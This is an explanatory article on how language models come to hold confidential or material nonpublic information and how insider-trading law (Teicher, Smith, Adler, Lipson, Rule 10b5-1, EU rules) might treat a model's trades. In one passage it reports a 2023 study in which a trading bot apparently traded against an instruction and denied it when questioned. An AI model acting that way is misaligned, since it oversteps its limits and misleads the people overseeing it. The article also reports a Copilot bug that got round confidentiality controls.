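# What it means for a language model to possess and use confidential information

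## Confidential information and the ways it reaches a language model

Confidential information is information that someone holds under a duty or agreement limiting who may see it or what they may do with it. Examples include trade secrets, patient records and the terms of an unannounced merger. In securities law, the important kind is material nonpublic information (MNPI), which is information about a security that is not public and that a reasonable investor would consider important. The rules often let a person have such information but not act on it. For example, a banker working on a merger has to read the merger papers but may not buy the target company's shares because of what she read.

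Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now handle the same papers. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, ranks summarising documents and extracting information from them first among its members' uses of generative AI in its review *GenAI*. If such a model then recommends a trade, someone may have to decide whether it used the confidential papers. There is little precedent for that decision. Michael, Griswold and colleagues write in *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information*, a briefing from the law firm Skadden, that they know of no reported case on insider trading by or through an AI model.

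### How a language model works

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Developers set these weights through training. In the first stage, pretraining, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, says this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of material, such as a hospital's radiology images or a bank's old research notes.

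Once training stops, the weights stay fixed while people use the model. They don't store the training documents as files that someone could open and read.

An answer also depends on the context, which is everything the model receives when it answers, including instructions, documents, search results and earlier messages. The user often types only a small part of the context, and the software around the model adds the rest.

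An agent is a model whose surrounding software lets it act as well as write. In the loop described in *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), the model produces text, and the software interprets that text as an action, such as a database search, and carries it out. The software then adds the result to the context and runs the model again. FINRA's member firms are beginning to explore several kinds of agent, including ones that generate trading strategies and execute the trades (Ruppert, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*).

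### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how evenly the probability spreads. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a toy customer-service agent with four possible next steps: look up the order, escalate the case, ask a question or deny the request. The scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, and the software draws one of the four steps at random. So for the same request, the agent doesn't take the most likely step in more than a third of runs. Halving the temperature raises the probability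 of that step to 87%, and doubling it lowers the probability to 45%. Each chosen token then joins the context for the next one, so a small early difference can lead to a different search or trade.

The same request can produce different answers even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the top-scoring token. Computers round when they add, so the order of the additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10^20) − 10^20 comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10^20 − 10^20) comes out as 0.1. Servers handle requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, traces most of the remaining variation to this effect, so a user's answer depends partly on how busy the server is. In a test by the company's researchers, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first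 102 tokens. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes the same effect, in which tiny rounding differences can change which token is chosen when the top two scores nearly tie.

Judging whether a model used a document in its prompt requires repeated runs with and without the document. If someone deletes it, runs the model once more and gets a different answer, the difference may be due to the deletion or to chance.

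### Three routes in, and the record each one leaves

In a hypothetical case, a team at a bank is advising a buyer that is about to take over Birch, a listed company, and a confidential memo sets out the plan. Elsewhere in the bank, a language model recommends buying Birch shares, and its written rationale cites rising sales and a low share price, both public. The memo could have reached the model in three ways.

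- Version A: the memo is in the prompt.
- Version B: the memo sits in a shared store that the agent can search.
- Version C: the memo was in the data that the bank used for fine-tuning.

In version A, an employee may have pasted the memo into the prompt, or the software may have attached it along with other files. The prompt is the trace, provided the bank keeps it. FINRA suggests that firms may want to store prompt and output logs and track which model version they used and when. The bank needs a record of the whole context, because it can include instructions and retrieved passages that the employee never sees. With that record, the bank can establish possession by reading it. The possession is temporary, because answering a question doesn't change the model's weights. A new session without the memo doesn't contain its information unless the software saved notes from the old one.

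In version B, the agent first has to run a search that brings up the memo. The text then enters the context, and the situation becomes the same as version A. Access logs can distinguish an agent that opened the memo from one that only could have. Microsoft's documentation for Copilot, its workplace assistant, describes log entries that identify the user, the time and the model version. They also list the files and emails that Copilot accessed, with any sensitivity label and whether Copilot read, created or modified them. With a log like that, the bank could establish that its agent read the memo at 10:42, but not whether the recommendation at 10:43 depended on it.

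Logs also expire and can be incomplete. Microsoft keeps these logs for 180 days by default. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218* concerns a flaw, reportedly fixed in August 2025, that let users get summaries of files from Copilot without any log entry, so a missing entry is weaker evidence than a recorded one. Sharing a document store between deals makes the problem worse. Michael and colleagues warn of "cross-deal contamination", where agents load documents from several active matters into a common knowledge base and a model working on one deal retrieves or infers the secrets of another.

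Version C leaves the poorest record. Training on the memo changes many weights slightly, and when the model later recommends Birch, no log entry connects the recommendation to the memo. The only remaining record is whatever the bank wrote down about its training data. Michael and colleagues advise firms to track each restricted data set's source, the limits on its use, the securities it affects, the people and systems allowed to access it, and the date it arrived. A bank that did this could show that the memo was used in training, but it still wouldn't know whether the model retained anything from it.

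For pretraining, the bank may not have even that much, because another company usually did the training. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that transparency about training data is limited and inconsistent across the industry, partly to protect developers' trade secrets. The bank may still be legally exposed. Gesmer's *AI, MNPI, and the SEC*, from another law firm, argues that a firm may face insider-trading liability for trades by a model trained on MNPI even if no human trader saw the data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has not yet brought a case on that theory.

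Information can also pass from one route to another. An agent may save a pasted memo to its memory files, which puts it in a store. A developer may fine-tune on logs of past conversations, which moves the memo from an old prompt into the weights. Developers also train models on the output of other models, a technique called distillation. If the first model's output restated the memo, the second could pick up its content without the memo appearing on a list of training documents. An investigator who finds nothing on one route should therefore check whether the information could have arrived by another.

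### Possession, disclosure and use

Possession means having the information available, whether in the prompt, in a store the model can search, or in its weights. Disclosure means revealing it to someone else. Use means letting it affect a decision or an output. A model can possess information without using or disclosing it, and can use it without disclosing it.

A model can possess confidential information without using it. Suppose the Birch memo is in the context and an employee asks the model to convert a table of office expenses into euros. The model has the memo, but the converted amounts are the same as they would be without it.

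A trading agent can use confidential information without disclosing it, for example by changing when it trades. Suppose the agent already planned to buy Birch shares in small lots over the next month. With the memo in its context, it instead buys the whole amount on Tuesday, two days before the takeover is announced. None of its messages mention the takeover, so a filter that scans its text for leaked secrets would find nothing. People have also been accused of trading on information that nobody disclosed. O'Melveny's *Insider Trading by Personal Betrayal* (2026) describes US charges against a man who allegedly took MNPI from his partner's work laptop and, without her knowledge, traded options on it for a profit of more than $2.7 million.

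The reverse happens when an agent is asked to send a client last week's files and attaches the memo without opening it. The client now has the secret, though it didn't affect anything the agent recommended or wrote. *Artificial Insider* (Manabat, 2026), a note on the risks for financial firms, likewise lists trading on nonpublic information and leaking it as separate dangers.

Real incidents can be hard to classify. In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed a bug that let Copilot summarise emails labelled confidential despite controls meant to prevent it (Underhill, 2026, *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls*). According to CPO Magazine, Microsoft said the summaries reached only people who already had access to the emails. If so, Copilot processed material it was not supposed to process but disclosed it to no one new. Copilot "used" the emails if summarising them counts as use, but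 not if use requires making a decision based on them, such as whether to buy or sell something.

The definition of use leaves unclear how much effect is enough. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) put a secret number in the context of eight commercial models, with instructions to protect it, and then made ordinary, unrelated requests. All eight models refused to reveal the number when asked outright, but their answers to the unrelated requests still varied with it. From those answers alone, the researchers could work out a four-digit secret exactly in 82% of cases for the most affected model, though for two of the eight they did no better than chance at that length. The proposed explanation is that a model told to protect a value systematically avoids it elsewhere, which leaves a pattern. The effect appears only when the instruction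 names the protected item, not when it is a general request to be discreet.

To judge whether a model used confidential information, we need to specify the decision at issue, here the recommendation to buy Birch, and what kind of effect on that decision matters. Counting any effect on any output as use would be too broad, since a model guarding a secret could then be "using" it while drafting a lunch invitation. The law is unsettled even for people. Michael and colleagues note that some courts require proof that a trader used the information, while others treat knowing possession at the time of the trade as sufficient.

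### Judging a person and judging a model

If a human analyst had recommended Birch, an investigator would ask her why and then check her answer against whether she had followed Birch before, when she opened the memo, and whom she phoned afterwards. She would also have had reasons to hold back. Manabat observes that people face social and moral counterweights as well as civil and criminal penalties, and that AI systems do not.

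The model will also produce fluent reasons for its recommendation. But its explanation is more text generated from the same weights and context, and may omit whatever determined the recommendation. The rising sales and the low share price may have been the cause, or the model may have mentioned them only because respectable recommendations usually do. Michael and colleagues cite a 2023 British study in which a trading bot reportedly disregarded an instruction not to trade on certain information and denied doing so when questioned.

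However, the bank can take Monday's context, delete the memo, run the model a few hundred times and count how often it still recommends Birch. It can't run this test on the analyst, because she can't forget the memo. The test is easiest in version A. In version B the bank also has to keep everything else the agent touched the same, which Hydari and Iqbal list as the assembled context, the search results, the saved memory, the available tools and the results those tools returned. Fixing the random draws does not stop a live database from changing. The model also has to be available. Fairoze and colleagues had to leave two of their eight models out of later analyses because the developer, xAI, had withdrawn them in May 2026.

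Version C has no line of text to delete. The proper comparison would be with a second model trained the same way but without the memo, which the bank is unlikely to have.

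## What the law requires: possession, awareness or use

The legal standard determines whether the bank needs that comparison. If buying Birch shares while holding the memo is unlawful, nobody has to find out whether the memo changed the recommendation. If the law forbids only trades made because of the memo, the outcome of the case may depend on the comparison.

American courts disagree about whether insider trading requires possession, awareness or use of inside information. No US statute defines insider trading. Courts derived the ban from section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which outlaws deception in connection with buying or selling securities, and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC wrote under it. According to Michael and colleagues, a person must buy or sell securities on the basis of material non-public information (MNPI), in breach of a duty of trust or confidence, and with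 scienter, the guilty state of mind required for liability. Deciding to keep shares one already owns generally doesn't count.

The dispute is about the words "on the basis of". The Supreme Court has never ruled on their meaning, and the federal appeals courts, each of which sets the law for its own region or "circuit", have interpreted them differently. *Scienter Potentia Est* (2025), a law-review note by Nelson, gives an example. An employee owns shares in her company and plans to sell them on Friday for the down payment on a house. She has no written trading plan. During the week she learns that a competitor is about to buy the company, and on Friday she sells anyway. Nelson assumes that the news played no part in her decision.

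Takeover bids usually raise the target's share price, so if the employee in the example had wanted to exploit the news, she would normally have kept her shares until the announcement. Her sale is, if anything, evidence that she didn't act on what she knew, but some US courts would not accept that as a defence.

### Knowing possession

The main case for a possession standard is the Second Circuit's *U.S. v. Teicher* (1993). Michael David, an associate at the law firm Paul Weiss, learned of clients' takeover plans, partly by reading the firm librarian's notebook of document requests, and told other people about them. One of them was Victor Teicher, an arbitrageur (here, someone who trades in the shares of takeover targets). The day David told him that Dominion Textile would bid for Avondale Mills, Teicher ordered 20,000 Avondale shares but could get only 3,500. He bought more the following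 week and made about $37,000 when Dominion announced its bid.

The trial judge had told the jury that the government only had to prove that Teicher and his co-defendant traded while knowingly in possession of the tips, not that they traded because of them. The defendants objected that a jury could then convict people who had relied on public information alone.

The appeals court upheld the convictions. In the opinion, which Justia publishes, the judges pointed out that section 10(b) requires only a loose link between deception and a trade, since it covers deception "in connection with" the trade. They also relied on an old maxim that someone with a duty of confidence must either disclose the information or abstain from trading. In their best-known argument, they wrote that a loaded weapon may stand unused, but "material information can not lay idle in the human brain". Someone who has it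 might make a new trade, change one she had already planned, or go ahead with a planned trade despite public news that gives her reason not to. In the last case, she trades as planned, but she does so because of the secret. The judges added that requiring proof of a causal link could make it hard to separate legitimate trades from illegitimate ones.

Strictly speaking, the court left the question open, because it thought no reasonable jury could believe that professional takeover traders had ignored tips like these. The Second Circuit made the standard binding in *Royer* (2008). In that circuit, the government must prove that the defendant knowingly had the MNPI at the time of the trade, but not why he traded. Nelson's employee is liable under that standard. She is probably liable in the First Circuit too, where Nelson finds a similar standard that requires the trader to have known that the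 information was nonpublic and material.

Neither the argument about idle information nor the one about proof applies neatly to a language model. The secret numbers in the experiment by Fairoze and colleagues weren't idle either, since they left traces in unrelated answers, but leaving such a trace is different from influencing a trade. Proof is difficult largely because of the limits of human witnesses. The bank can rerun its model without the memo, but the difficulty returns when the memo is in the weights.

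### Actual use

The Ninth Circuit rejected the possession standard in *United States v. Smith* (1998). Smith, a vice president of PDA, knew its revenue was falling well short of its forecast. He sold shares and sold short, which means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. He had said beforehand, "I'm going to short the stock because I know its going to go down".

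The government argued that his knowing possession was enough. The judges disagreed, because section 10(b) is a law against fraud, and fraud requires an intent to deceive. In their view, an insider who has information but doesn't use it has no advantage over the person on the other side of the trade. They reasoned that an investor who learns a secret and then carries out an earlier plan intends only to follow the plan and not to cheat anyone. They also feared that a possession standard would bring insider trading close to a strict liability crime, one that requires no guilty mind, even though a conviction could mean ten years in prison at the time.

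In the Ninth Circuit, the government must prove that the defendant traded because of the information, though it doesn't have to be the only reason. Smith objected that the jury instructions required only that the information be a "significant factor" in his decision, but the court held that this was enough.

The judges refused to presume use from possession, since a criminal court may not shift the burden of proof to the accused. But they thought prosecutors could usually prove use with circumstantial evidence. Their example was a person who has never invested before, learns a secret, and the next day puts a large sum into options that pay off only if the share price rises. Nelson's employee has done nothing like this, so under this standard she cannot be convicted unless the government shows that information about the merger influenced her.

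The level-playing-field argument assumes that a person can know something and decide as though she didn't. But a trader who sincerely believes that she ignored what she knew about a merger may be wrong. The Ninth Circuit gave a fair account of the worry that such knowledge can have subtle and perhaps unconscious effects, but it answered only that prosecutors should prove them.

### A presumption of use

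Some months before *Smith*, the Eleventh Circuit tried to meet both concerns in *SEC v. Adler* (1998). It required use but held that when an insider trades while possessing MNPI, "a strong inference arises" that he used it. The insider can then offer evidence that the information did not cause the trade, and the jury weighs all the evidence.

One of the defendants, Harvey Pegram, was a director of Comptronix who sold shares in 1989 after hearing nonpublic information at a board meeting. He had strong evidence that he already planned to sell 20,000 shares. Pegram wanted to buy an eighteen-wheel truck for his son's business, according to Horwich's *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* (2023). The court still left the matter to a jury, because what he heard at the meeting might have led him to sell sooner or accept a different price. An earlier intention to sell is therefore a full answer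 only if it also explains when the insider sold and on what terms.

Pegram's sales in 1992, after he had left the company, show how hard it can be to tell whether someone used inside information. He said that he had planned to sell 150,000 shares that November, and he and his wife did sell 150,000. But at 7:53 on the morning of 16 November, he began a 72-second phone call with a director who had just learned of a possible fraud at Comptronix. He called his wife at 7:55, and at 8:07 she told her stockbroker to sell the first 50,000 shares. The court held that a reasonable jury could believe either that he was following his plan or that he was acting on the director's call.

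The Seventh Circuit's *Securities and Exchange Com'n v. Lipson* (2002) explained which side has to prove what. David Lipson ran Supercuts, a chain of hair salons. He sold 365,000 shares at more than $9 each, knowing that the company's results were worse than expected. When the company announced the news, the price fell to $6.50 before recovering somewhat. Lipson said he had sold only to carry out an estate plan for his son.

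Under the court's approach, the SEC always bears the burden of persuasion, so it has to convince the jury that the information influenced the sale. The defendant has only a burden of production, meaning that he must offer some evidence of an innocent explanation or lose without the jury deciding the point. Lipson met that burden with his estate plan, but the jury found against him. The judges also approved an instruction that he should win if he would have sold the same amounts on the same dates without the information.

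Nelson thinks that the Supreme Court should adopt this approach. The employee in her example would face a presumption that she used the merger news, and could rebut it by calling people to whom she had mentioned the house. That seems fair to this employee, but an equally innocent one who had told nobody would have little more than her own word. Nelson also reports an objection by the law professor Andrew Verstein and others that the presumption may not differ much in practice from the Ninth Circuit's rule if "some evidence" of a lawful motive is enough to overcome it.

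The choice of standard often matters less for human defendants than the amount of debate suggests. As Nelson notes, defendants commonly deny having the information, and the same evidence, such as a phone call followed by a hurried trade, is used to prove both possession and use. With a model, however, logs may show that the Birch memo was in the prompt. Possession is then no longer in doubt, and the whole dispute is about whether possession is enough, which the circuits disagree on.

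### The SEC's awareness rule

After losing the argument in *Adler* and *Smith*, the SEC tried to settle the question by regulation. Under Rule 10b5-1(b), adopted in 2000, a trade is "on the basis of" MNPI if the trader "was aware of" the information when she made the trade. The Eleventh Circuit had suggested in a footnote that the SEC could adopt a possession rule if the presumption hampered enforcement too much.

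The SEC defended the rule with a version of the idle-information argument, arguing that a trader who is aware of inside information "inevitably makes use of the information". The rule exempts some people, chiefly those who arranged a trade before they learned the information. The Seventh Circuit thought that because of these exceptions the rule "preserves a diminished requirement of causality", but the SEC meant the listed defences to be the only ones. Nelson's employee loses under the rule because she was aware of the merger and had only an informal intention to sell, which is not a listed defence.

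Horwich points out that the SEC undercut its own claim of inevitability. When it proposed the rule, it described a person who decides to trade, then learns MNPI before the trade goes through, and said the trade shouldn't automatically be illegal. It is also unclear how awareness differs from knowing possession. The SEC called its standard "closer to" knowing possession than to use, and several courts treat the two as the same. In 2022 the SEC added that a person is aware if she knows that the information is material and nonpublic, consciously avoids knowing it, or is reckless in not knowing it. An employee who avoids looking at what her trading agent has read could therefore still count as aware, though the next section takes up the separate problem of whose awareness counts.

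Horwich's larger claim is that the rule is invalid. Section 10(b) makes it unlawful to "use or employ" a deceptive device, so, he argues, the SEC can't punish a trade in which nobody used the information. This argument is less decisive than it sounds, because the statute forbids using the deceptive device. On the Second Circuit's view, that device is trading in silence while under a duty to speak, which deceives the other side whatever the trader's motive.

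Following the law professor Donna Nagy, Horwich would apply knowing possession to directors, officers and controlling shareholders who trade in their own company's shares, because they owe its shareholders disclosure before they trade. He would require use in cases of misappropriation, where someone trades on information entrusted to him without telling its source. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997), the Supreme Court described that kind of fraud as complete when the person "uses the information" to trade. O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was preparing a takeover bid, and he bought shares and options in the target. The Birch case closely resembles his, since the bank received the memo from the buyer and owes its duty to the buyer. If Horwich is right, the government would have to prove use against the bank even if possession were enough against Birch's own directors.

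The rule's position has also weakened because courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. They had done so for four decades under the Chevron doctrine, which the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. Two defence lawyers, Axelrod and Engelmyer, in *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* (2025), expect that courts may now read section 10(b) for themselves and prefer a use standard. The Eighth Circuit in 2008 and the Eleventh in 2016 had already required actual use without applying the SEC's definition. The rule remains the SEC's position, but a bank can't be sure whether a court will follow it.

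This argument hardly matters for tender offers, which are public offers to buy shares directly from a company's shareholders. Under SEC Rule 14e-3, once a bidder has taken substantial steps towards a tender offer, other people who possess material information about it may not trade until that information is public. As the Eleventh Circuit noted, the Supreme Court has accepted that the SEC may ban some trades in this setting that are not themselves fraudulent. If the buyer in the Birch case plans a tender offer, proof of use is unnecessary.

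A drawback of standards that ignore motive is that unwanted information can prevent people from trading. *Insider Tainting* opens with Mark Cuban, the owner of the Dallas Mavericks basketball team, who learned confidential news from a chief executive and replied, "Well, now I'm screwed. I can't sell." The article also reports a joke among fund investors about deliberately sending information to a rival shareholder. A trading agent that reads incoming email would be an easy target for this tactic. Anyone who sent it the Birch memo could cast doubt on its next trade in Birch, even if it had been about to make that trade anyway.

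### Mixed motives and mosaics

Lipson may have wanted both to help his son and to avoid a loss. The Seventh Circuit held that the first purpose wouldn't excuse the second. Judge Richard Posner explained (quoted in Wisconsin Law Journal, 2002) that otherwise any insider could set up an estate plan that required him to sell shares from time to time but left the dates and amounts to him. He could then sell whenever he heard bad news and give the plan as his reason. Posner compared him to someone who robs a bank to give the money to charity.

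The same reasoning applies to the model's written rationale for buying Birch. Even if the model relied on the rising sales and the low share price, it may also have relied on the memo. Under *Lipson*, the public reasons clear the bank only if they would have led to the same purchase, in the same amount and on the same date. A plausible list of public reasons shows only that someone could have bought Birch without the memo.

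Axelrod and Engelmyer describe a related defence that AI makes easy to construct. A person receives a tip about a company, asks an AI tool about its shares, gets a detailed case for buying, and later says that she traded on the analysis. This would do little for her under a knowing-possession standard, but Axelrod and Engelmyer think it could work under a use standard and might create reasonable doubt in a criminal trial. A careful prosecutor would ask why she typed in that company's name. If the tip sent her to the tool, it still caused the trade, even though the analysis came in between.

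Defendants also appeal to the mosaic theory, which concerns a different part of the offence, whether the trader had MNPI at all. Analysts routinely combine public facts with small pieces of nonpublic information, such as a remark by a company official, to form a picture that no single piece contains. Under the mosaic theory, they may trade on that picture if no single nonpublic piece is material by itself. If one piece is material, the theory offers no protection, however many other pieces the analyst used. Teicher described his own work as combining public information with rumours and "tidbits", and the court replied that a trader who knows one tidbit to be material would hardly treat it as irrelevant to the whole. Axelrod and Engelmyer list Raj Rajaratnam, Rajat Gupta and Doug Whitman among the prominent defendants for whom the mosaic defence failed.

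Language models make mosaics easily, and Michael and colleagues expect them to extend this kind of research by finding patterns across large and varied data sets. They add that the nonpublic pieces must also be free of restrictions that would make trading on them improper. Suppose the bank keeps the Birch memo away from its model but leaves it the deal team's travel bookings and meeting calendars. Each booking or calendar entry may be immaterial on its own, yet the model could infer the takeover from them together. The bank would then have to argue both that each piece was immaterial and that the terms on which it held the records allowed it to trade on them.

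### Europe and trade secrets

The European Union defines insider dealing by statute, while the United States relies on case law. Under article 8(1) of the EU's Market Abuse Regulation, insider dealing occurs when a person "possesses inside information and uses that information" to trade in the securities concerned. *Duty Bound* (Sack and Ronald, 2024), which compares the two systems, nevertheless describes the EU's as based on possession at the time of the trade, with exceptions for legitimate activity. EU law connects possession to use by presuming that someone who trades while holding inside information has used it, unless the trader rebuts the presumption. Nelson's employee would therefore start from roughly the same position as in the Eleventh Circuit.

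The larger difference is that the EU doesn't require a breach of duty. It is enough that the person knew, or ought to have known, that she had inside information. In the United States, the scope of the offence can depend on an employer's trading policy. Sack and Ronald give the example of Matthew Panuwat, who learned that another company was about to acquire his employer, Medivation, and traded in the securities of a different company in the same sector. In April 2024 a jury found that this was insider trading. A key issue was whether Medivation's policy covered other companies' shares. A bank that checks only whether its model traded in Birch could therefore overlook a purchase of shares in Birch's closest competitor.

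Trade-secret law has a broader idea of use. A company that improperly obtains a rival's secret process can be liable without copying it, for example if the secret shows which experiments to skip and so speeds up the company's own research. Even if the final product looks completely independent, the company has used the secret if it saved time and money. If a research model with a rival's laboratory notes in its context suggests the right compound at the first attempt, the company can't defend itself by arguing that its own chemists would have found the compound in two years. The same idea appears on a smaller scale in *Adler*, where the board's news could count against Pegram even if it only made him sell sooner.

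### What "on the basis of" can mean

These cases reflect three ideas of how information can be linked to a decision. The information may be a necessary cause, meaning the person would have decided differently without it. It may be a contributing cause, one of several things that moved her. Or she may have been aware of it, whether or not it influenced her. *Lipson*'s instruction about the same dates and amounts tests for a necessary cause, *Smith*'s "significant factor" is closer to a contributing cause, and Rule 10b5-1(b) requires only awareness.

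Information can be a contributing cause of a decision without being a necessary one if other grounds would have produced the same decision. Suppose an analyst reads the Birch memo and a glowing public sales report on the same morning, and either alone would have persuaded her to buy 1,000 shares that day. She weighs both and buys. Under the *Lipson* instruction she didn't use the memo, because she would have made the same purchase without it. Under *Smith* a jury could still find that the memo was a significant factor. Neither court had to decide such a case, and it is unclear how either would.

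Philosophers use the term "basing relation" for the link between a belief or decision and the reasons it actually rests on, as opposed to reasons the person merely has. For example, a doctor may have test results that fully justify her diagnosis but still have made it on a hunch.

One natural account is that a decision rests on a reason if the reason caused it. But a reason can cause a decision even when its content plays no part. Suppose the Birch memo is so long that the software drops an old, pessimistic report on Birch to make room for it, and the model then recommends buying. The memo caused the recommendation, but any document of that length would have done the same. Another account is that a decision rests on a reason if the person would have decided differently without it. This gives the wrong answer for the analyst who had two sufficient reasons. Some philosophers add that the person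 must regard the reason as supporting her decision. That may help with people, but it is hard to say what would satisfy this requirement in a language model.

With a model, the distinction between kinds of cause can also be expressed in numbers. Suppose the bank runs a removal test, comparing the model's recommendations with and without the memo. The model recommends Birch in 90 of 100 runs with the memo and in 60 of 100 without it. If each run with the memo is paired with a run that has the same random draws but no memo, at most 60 of the 90 recommendations would have appeared anyway, so at least 30 depended on the memo. At most 40 did, because only 40 runs without the memo failed to recommend Birch. Leaving sampling error aside, the probability that the memo was necessary for any one of the 90 recommendations is therefore between 30/90 (33%) and 40/90 (44%).

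In an ordinary civil case, the SEC must show that its account is more likely than not. These figures alone would not be enough under a strict necessary-cause test, even though the memo made the recommendation 50% more likely. If the question is whether the memo contributed, the same figures are good evidence for the SEC.

### The standards applied to Birch

Suppose the memo was in the prompt, the responsible people at the bank knew it was there, and the bank bought Birch shares on the model's recommendation. The table shows whether the memo and the purchase would be linked in the way each standard requires, given three possible results of a removal test. It leaves out the other elements, such as duty and scienter, and any special defence for firms with information barriers.

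| Standard | Who must prove what | Without the memo, no purchase | Without the memo, a smaller and later purchase | Without the memo, the same purchase on the same day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing possession (*Teicher*, *Royer*) | The government proves that the bank knowingly had the memo when it bought | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Awareness (Rule 10b5-1(b)) | The government proves awareness; the bank may invoke a listed defence | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a listed defence applies |
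| Actual use (*Smith*) | The government proves that the memo was a significant factor | Yes | Probably, since the memo shaped the trade | Unclear; the memo may have contributed, but the test gives no evidence of it |
| Presumption of use (*Adler*, *Lipson*) | Possession supports an inference of use; the bank must produce contrary evidence; the SEC must persuade the jury | Yes | Yes, since date and amount count | No, if the jury accepts the test |
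| EU Market Abuse Regulation | Possession supports a presumption of use, which the bank may rebut | Yes | Probably | Open to rebuttal |
| Tender-offer rule (14e-3), if it applies | The government proves possession of material information about the offer | Yes | Yes | Yes |

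## Whose knowledge and intent count when a model acts

The table above assumed that the responsible people at the bank knew the memo was in the prompt, but often they won't. An agent can find the memo in a shared store and trade a minute later with nobody watching. A person can also know about the takeover when the model she consults has no information about it. Courts and regulators wrote the standards for people, and US law also requires scienter, a guilty state of mind. A model isn't a legal person, so a court has to decide whose state of mind to examine.

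### The person knows and the model doesn't

Suppose a friend at the bank tells an investor about the takeover. On Monday evening a chatbot writes the investor a four-page argument for buying Birch, and on Tuesday she buys 5,000 shares.

She could then try the defence that Axelrod and Engelmyer describe, and say she traded on the AI's analysis. They point out that she could have tried the same defence ten years ago with Google searches, but AI makes it much easier to get a coherent investment case. The model had no secret to use, so the outcome depends entirely on what she knew and intended.

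The four pages help her only where the law requires that she used the tip. In the Ninth Circuit, they would be a dated record of another reason for the trade. Under the presumption of use, they probably meet her burden of production, but she would still lose if the SEC persuaded the jury that she wouldn't have bought 5,000 shares that Tuesday without the tip.

To test how much the document proves, an investigator could ask the chatbot the same question about 100 similar companies. If it recommends buying 70 of them, she would have received a favourable report on most companies she might have asked about, so the report can't explain why she chose Birch. The chat log may also show that she asked for "the case for buying Birch", or that she repeated the question until she liked the answer.

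The defence is much stronger if the tool chose Birch. Suppose she has it rank the same 100 companies every month and always buys the top three in equal amounts. The day after the tip, Birch comes second. The tip determined neither the company nor the amount, and a jury could well believe that she would have bought Birch anyway. Axelrod and Engelmyer mention a routine investment strategy as possible evidence.

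### The model has the memo and nobody near the trade knows

The bank's deal team always knows about the takeover, but suppose nobody who built, ran or supervised the trading agent did. An engineer mistakenly connected the agent to a folder containing deal papers, and the agent found the memo and bought Birch.

Michael and colleagues would look for scienter among the staff who designed, deployed or supervised the agent or set its permissions. They would ask whether those staff knew, or consciously avoided knowing, that the agent could use MNPI in breach of a duty. On this view, the SEC doesn't have to show that the model itself intended anything. It can ask how the bank approved the model's data sources, whether anyone knew that they included MNPI, and whether a person reviewed the model's output.

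The case then depends on the engineer's state of mind. If she knew that the folder held deal papers and that the agent would trade on them, a court may attribute her knowledge to the bank. If a colleague warned her that the folder might hold deal papers and she said she would rather not check, she consciously avoided knowing, and her position is hardly better. But if she ticked the wrong box by mistake, nobody had the required state of mind, and the insider-trading case would probably fail even if a removal test proved that the memo caused the trade. The bank might still have breached its separate duty to guard against misuse of MNPI, which doesn't require a guilty mind.

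This approach needs no new law, and it is probably the best guide to what a US court would do today. Its weakness is that a bank faces less legal risk if its staff know little about what their agents read. As a remedy, Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, suggests that a court might find wilful blindness if a firm could have learned a fact with a quick, easy search and didn't run it. This can't apply to everyone, since the bank's rules forbid traders to search the deal team's files. It makes more sense for the people whose job was to check the folder, such as the engineer or the compliance officer who approved the connection.

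Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a different solution in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. They argue that AI programs don't have intentions as humans do, so laws that depend on intention might leave harmful uses of AI unpunished. They would instead ask whether the people who designed, maintained and deployed the program acted reasonably, even where the law would require recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human. The bank could then be liable for the wrongly ticked box if a reasonable bank would have checked the folder. It also couldn't lower its duty of care by giving a person's job to an agent.

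They would still use the language of intention where a rule can't work without it, presuming that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Tort law similarly treats a person who knows his act is substantially certain to injure someone as if he had wanted the injury.

Their main argument is that requiring proof of a mental state protects liberty, and a program has no liberty to protect. In *Counterman v. Colorado*, the US Supreme Court required prosecutors in online threat cases to show that the speaker understood he was putting people in fear, because a looser rule could scare others out of lawful speech. The threat of prosecution doesn't make a program cautious. But the engineer, unlike the program, might go to prison, and she has the same interest in liberty as any other defendant. The argument therefore works better for civil penalties against the bank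 than for criminal charges against her. It would also require a change in the law, since carelessness alone doesn't amount to scienter under section 10(b).

A third group of scholars would attribute knowledge or intent to the system, or to the firm through it. *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), by the law professor Mihailis Diamantis, argues that because the law defines corporate misconduct as misconduct by employees, firms that hand decisions to algorithms will become increasingly immune from liability. Diamantis applies a philosophical thesis that a mind includes any system that sufficiently assists its thinking. A corporation's mind could then include its algorithms, just as a person's could include her address book.

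*Employed Algorithms* (2022) offers a more practical test. A corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. If the algorithm then causes harm, the corporation is liable as if a human employee had caused it. The bank chooses the trading agent's folders, instructions and limits, and keeps the profits, so the agent would probably count as its employee, and an honest mistake with a tick box would no longer protect the bank.

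The test is harder to apply if another company trained the model on the memo, because the bank has little control over what is in the weights. The test also doesn't settle what the agent knew. A human employee who read the memo would have understood that it was secret, but it isn't obvious that the agent did.

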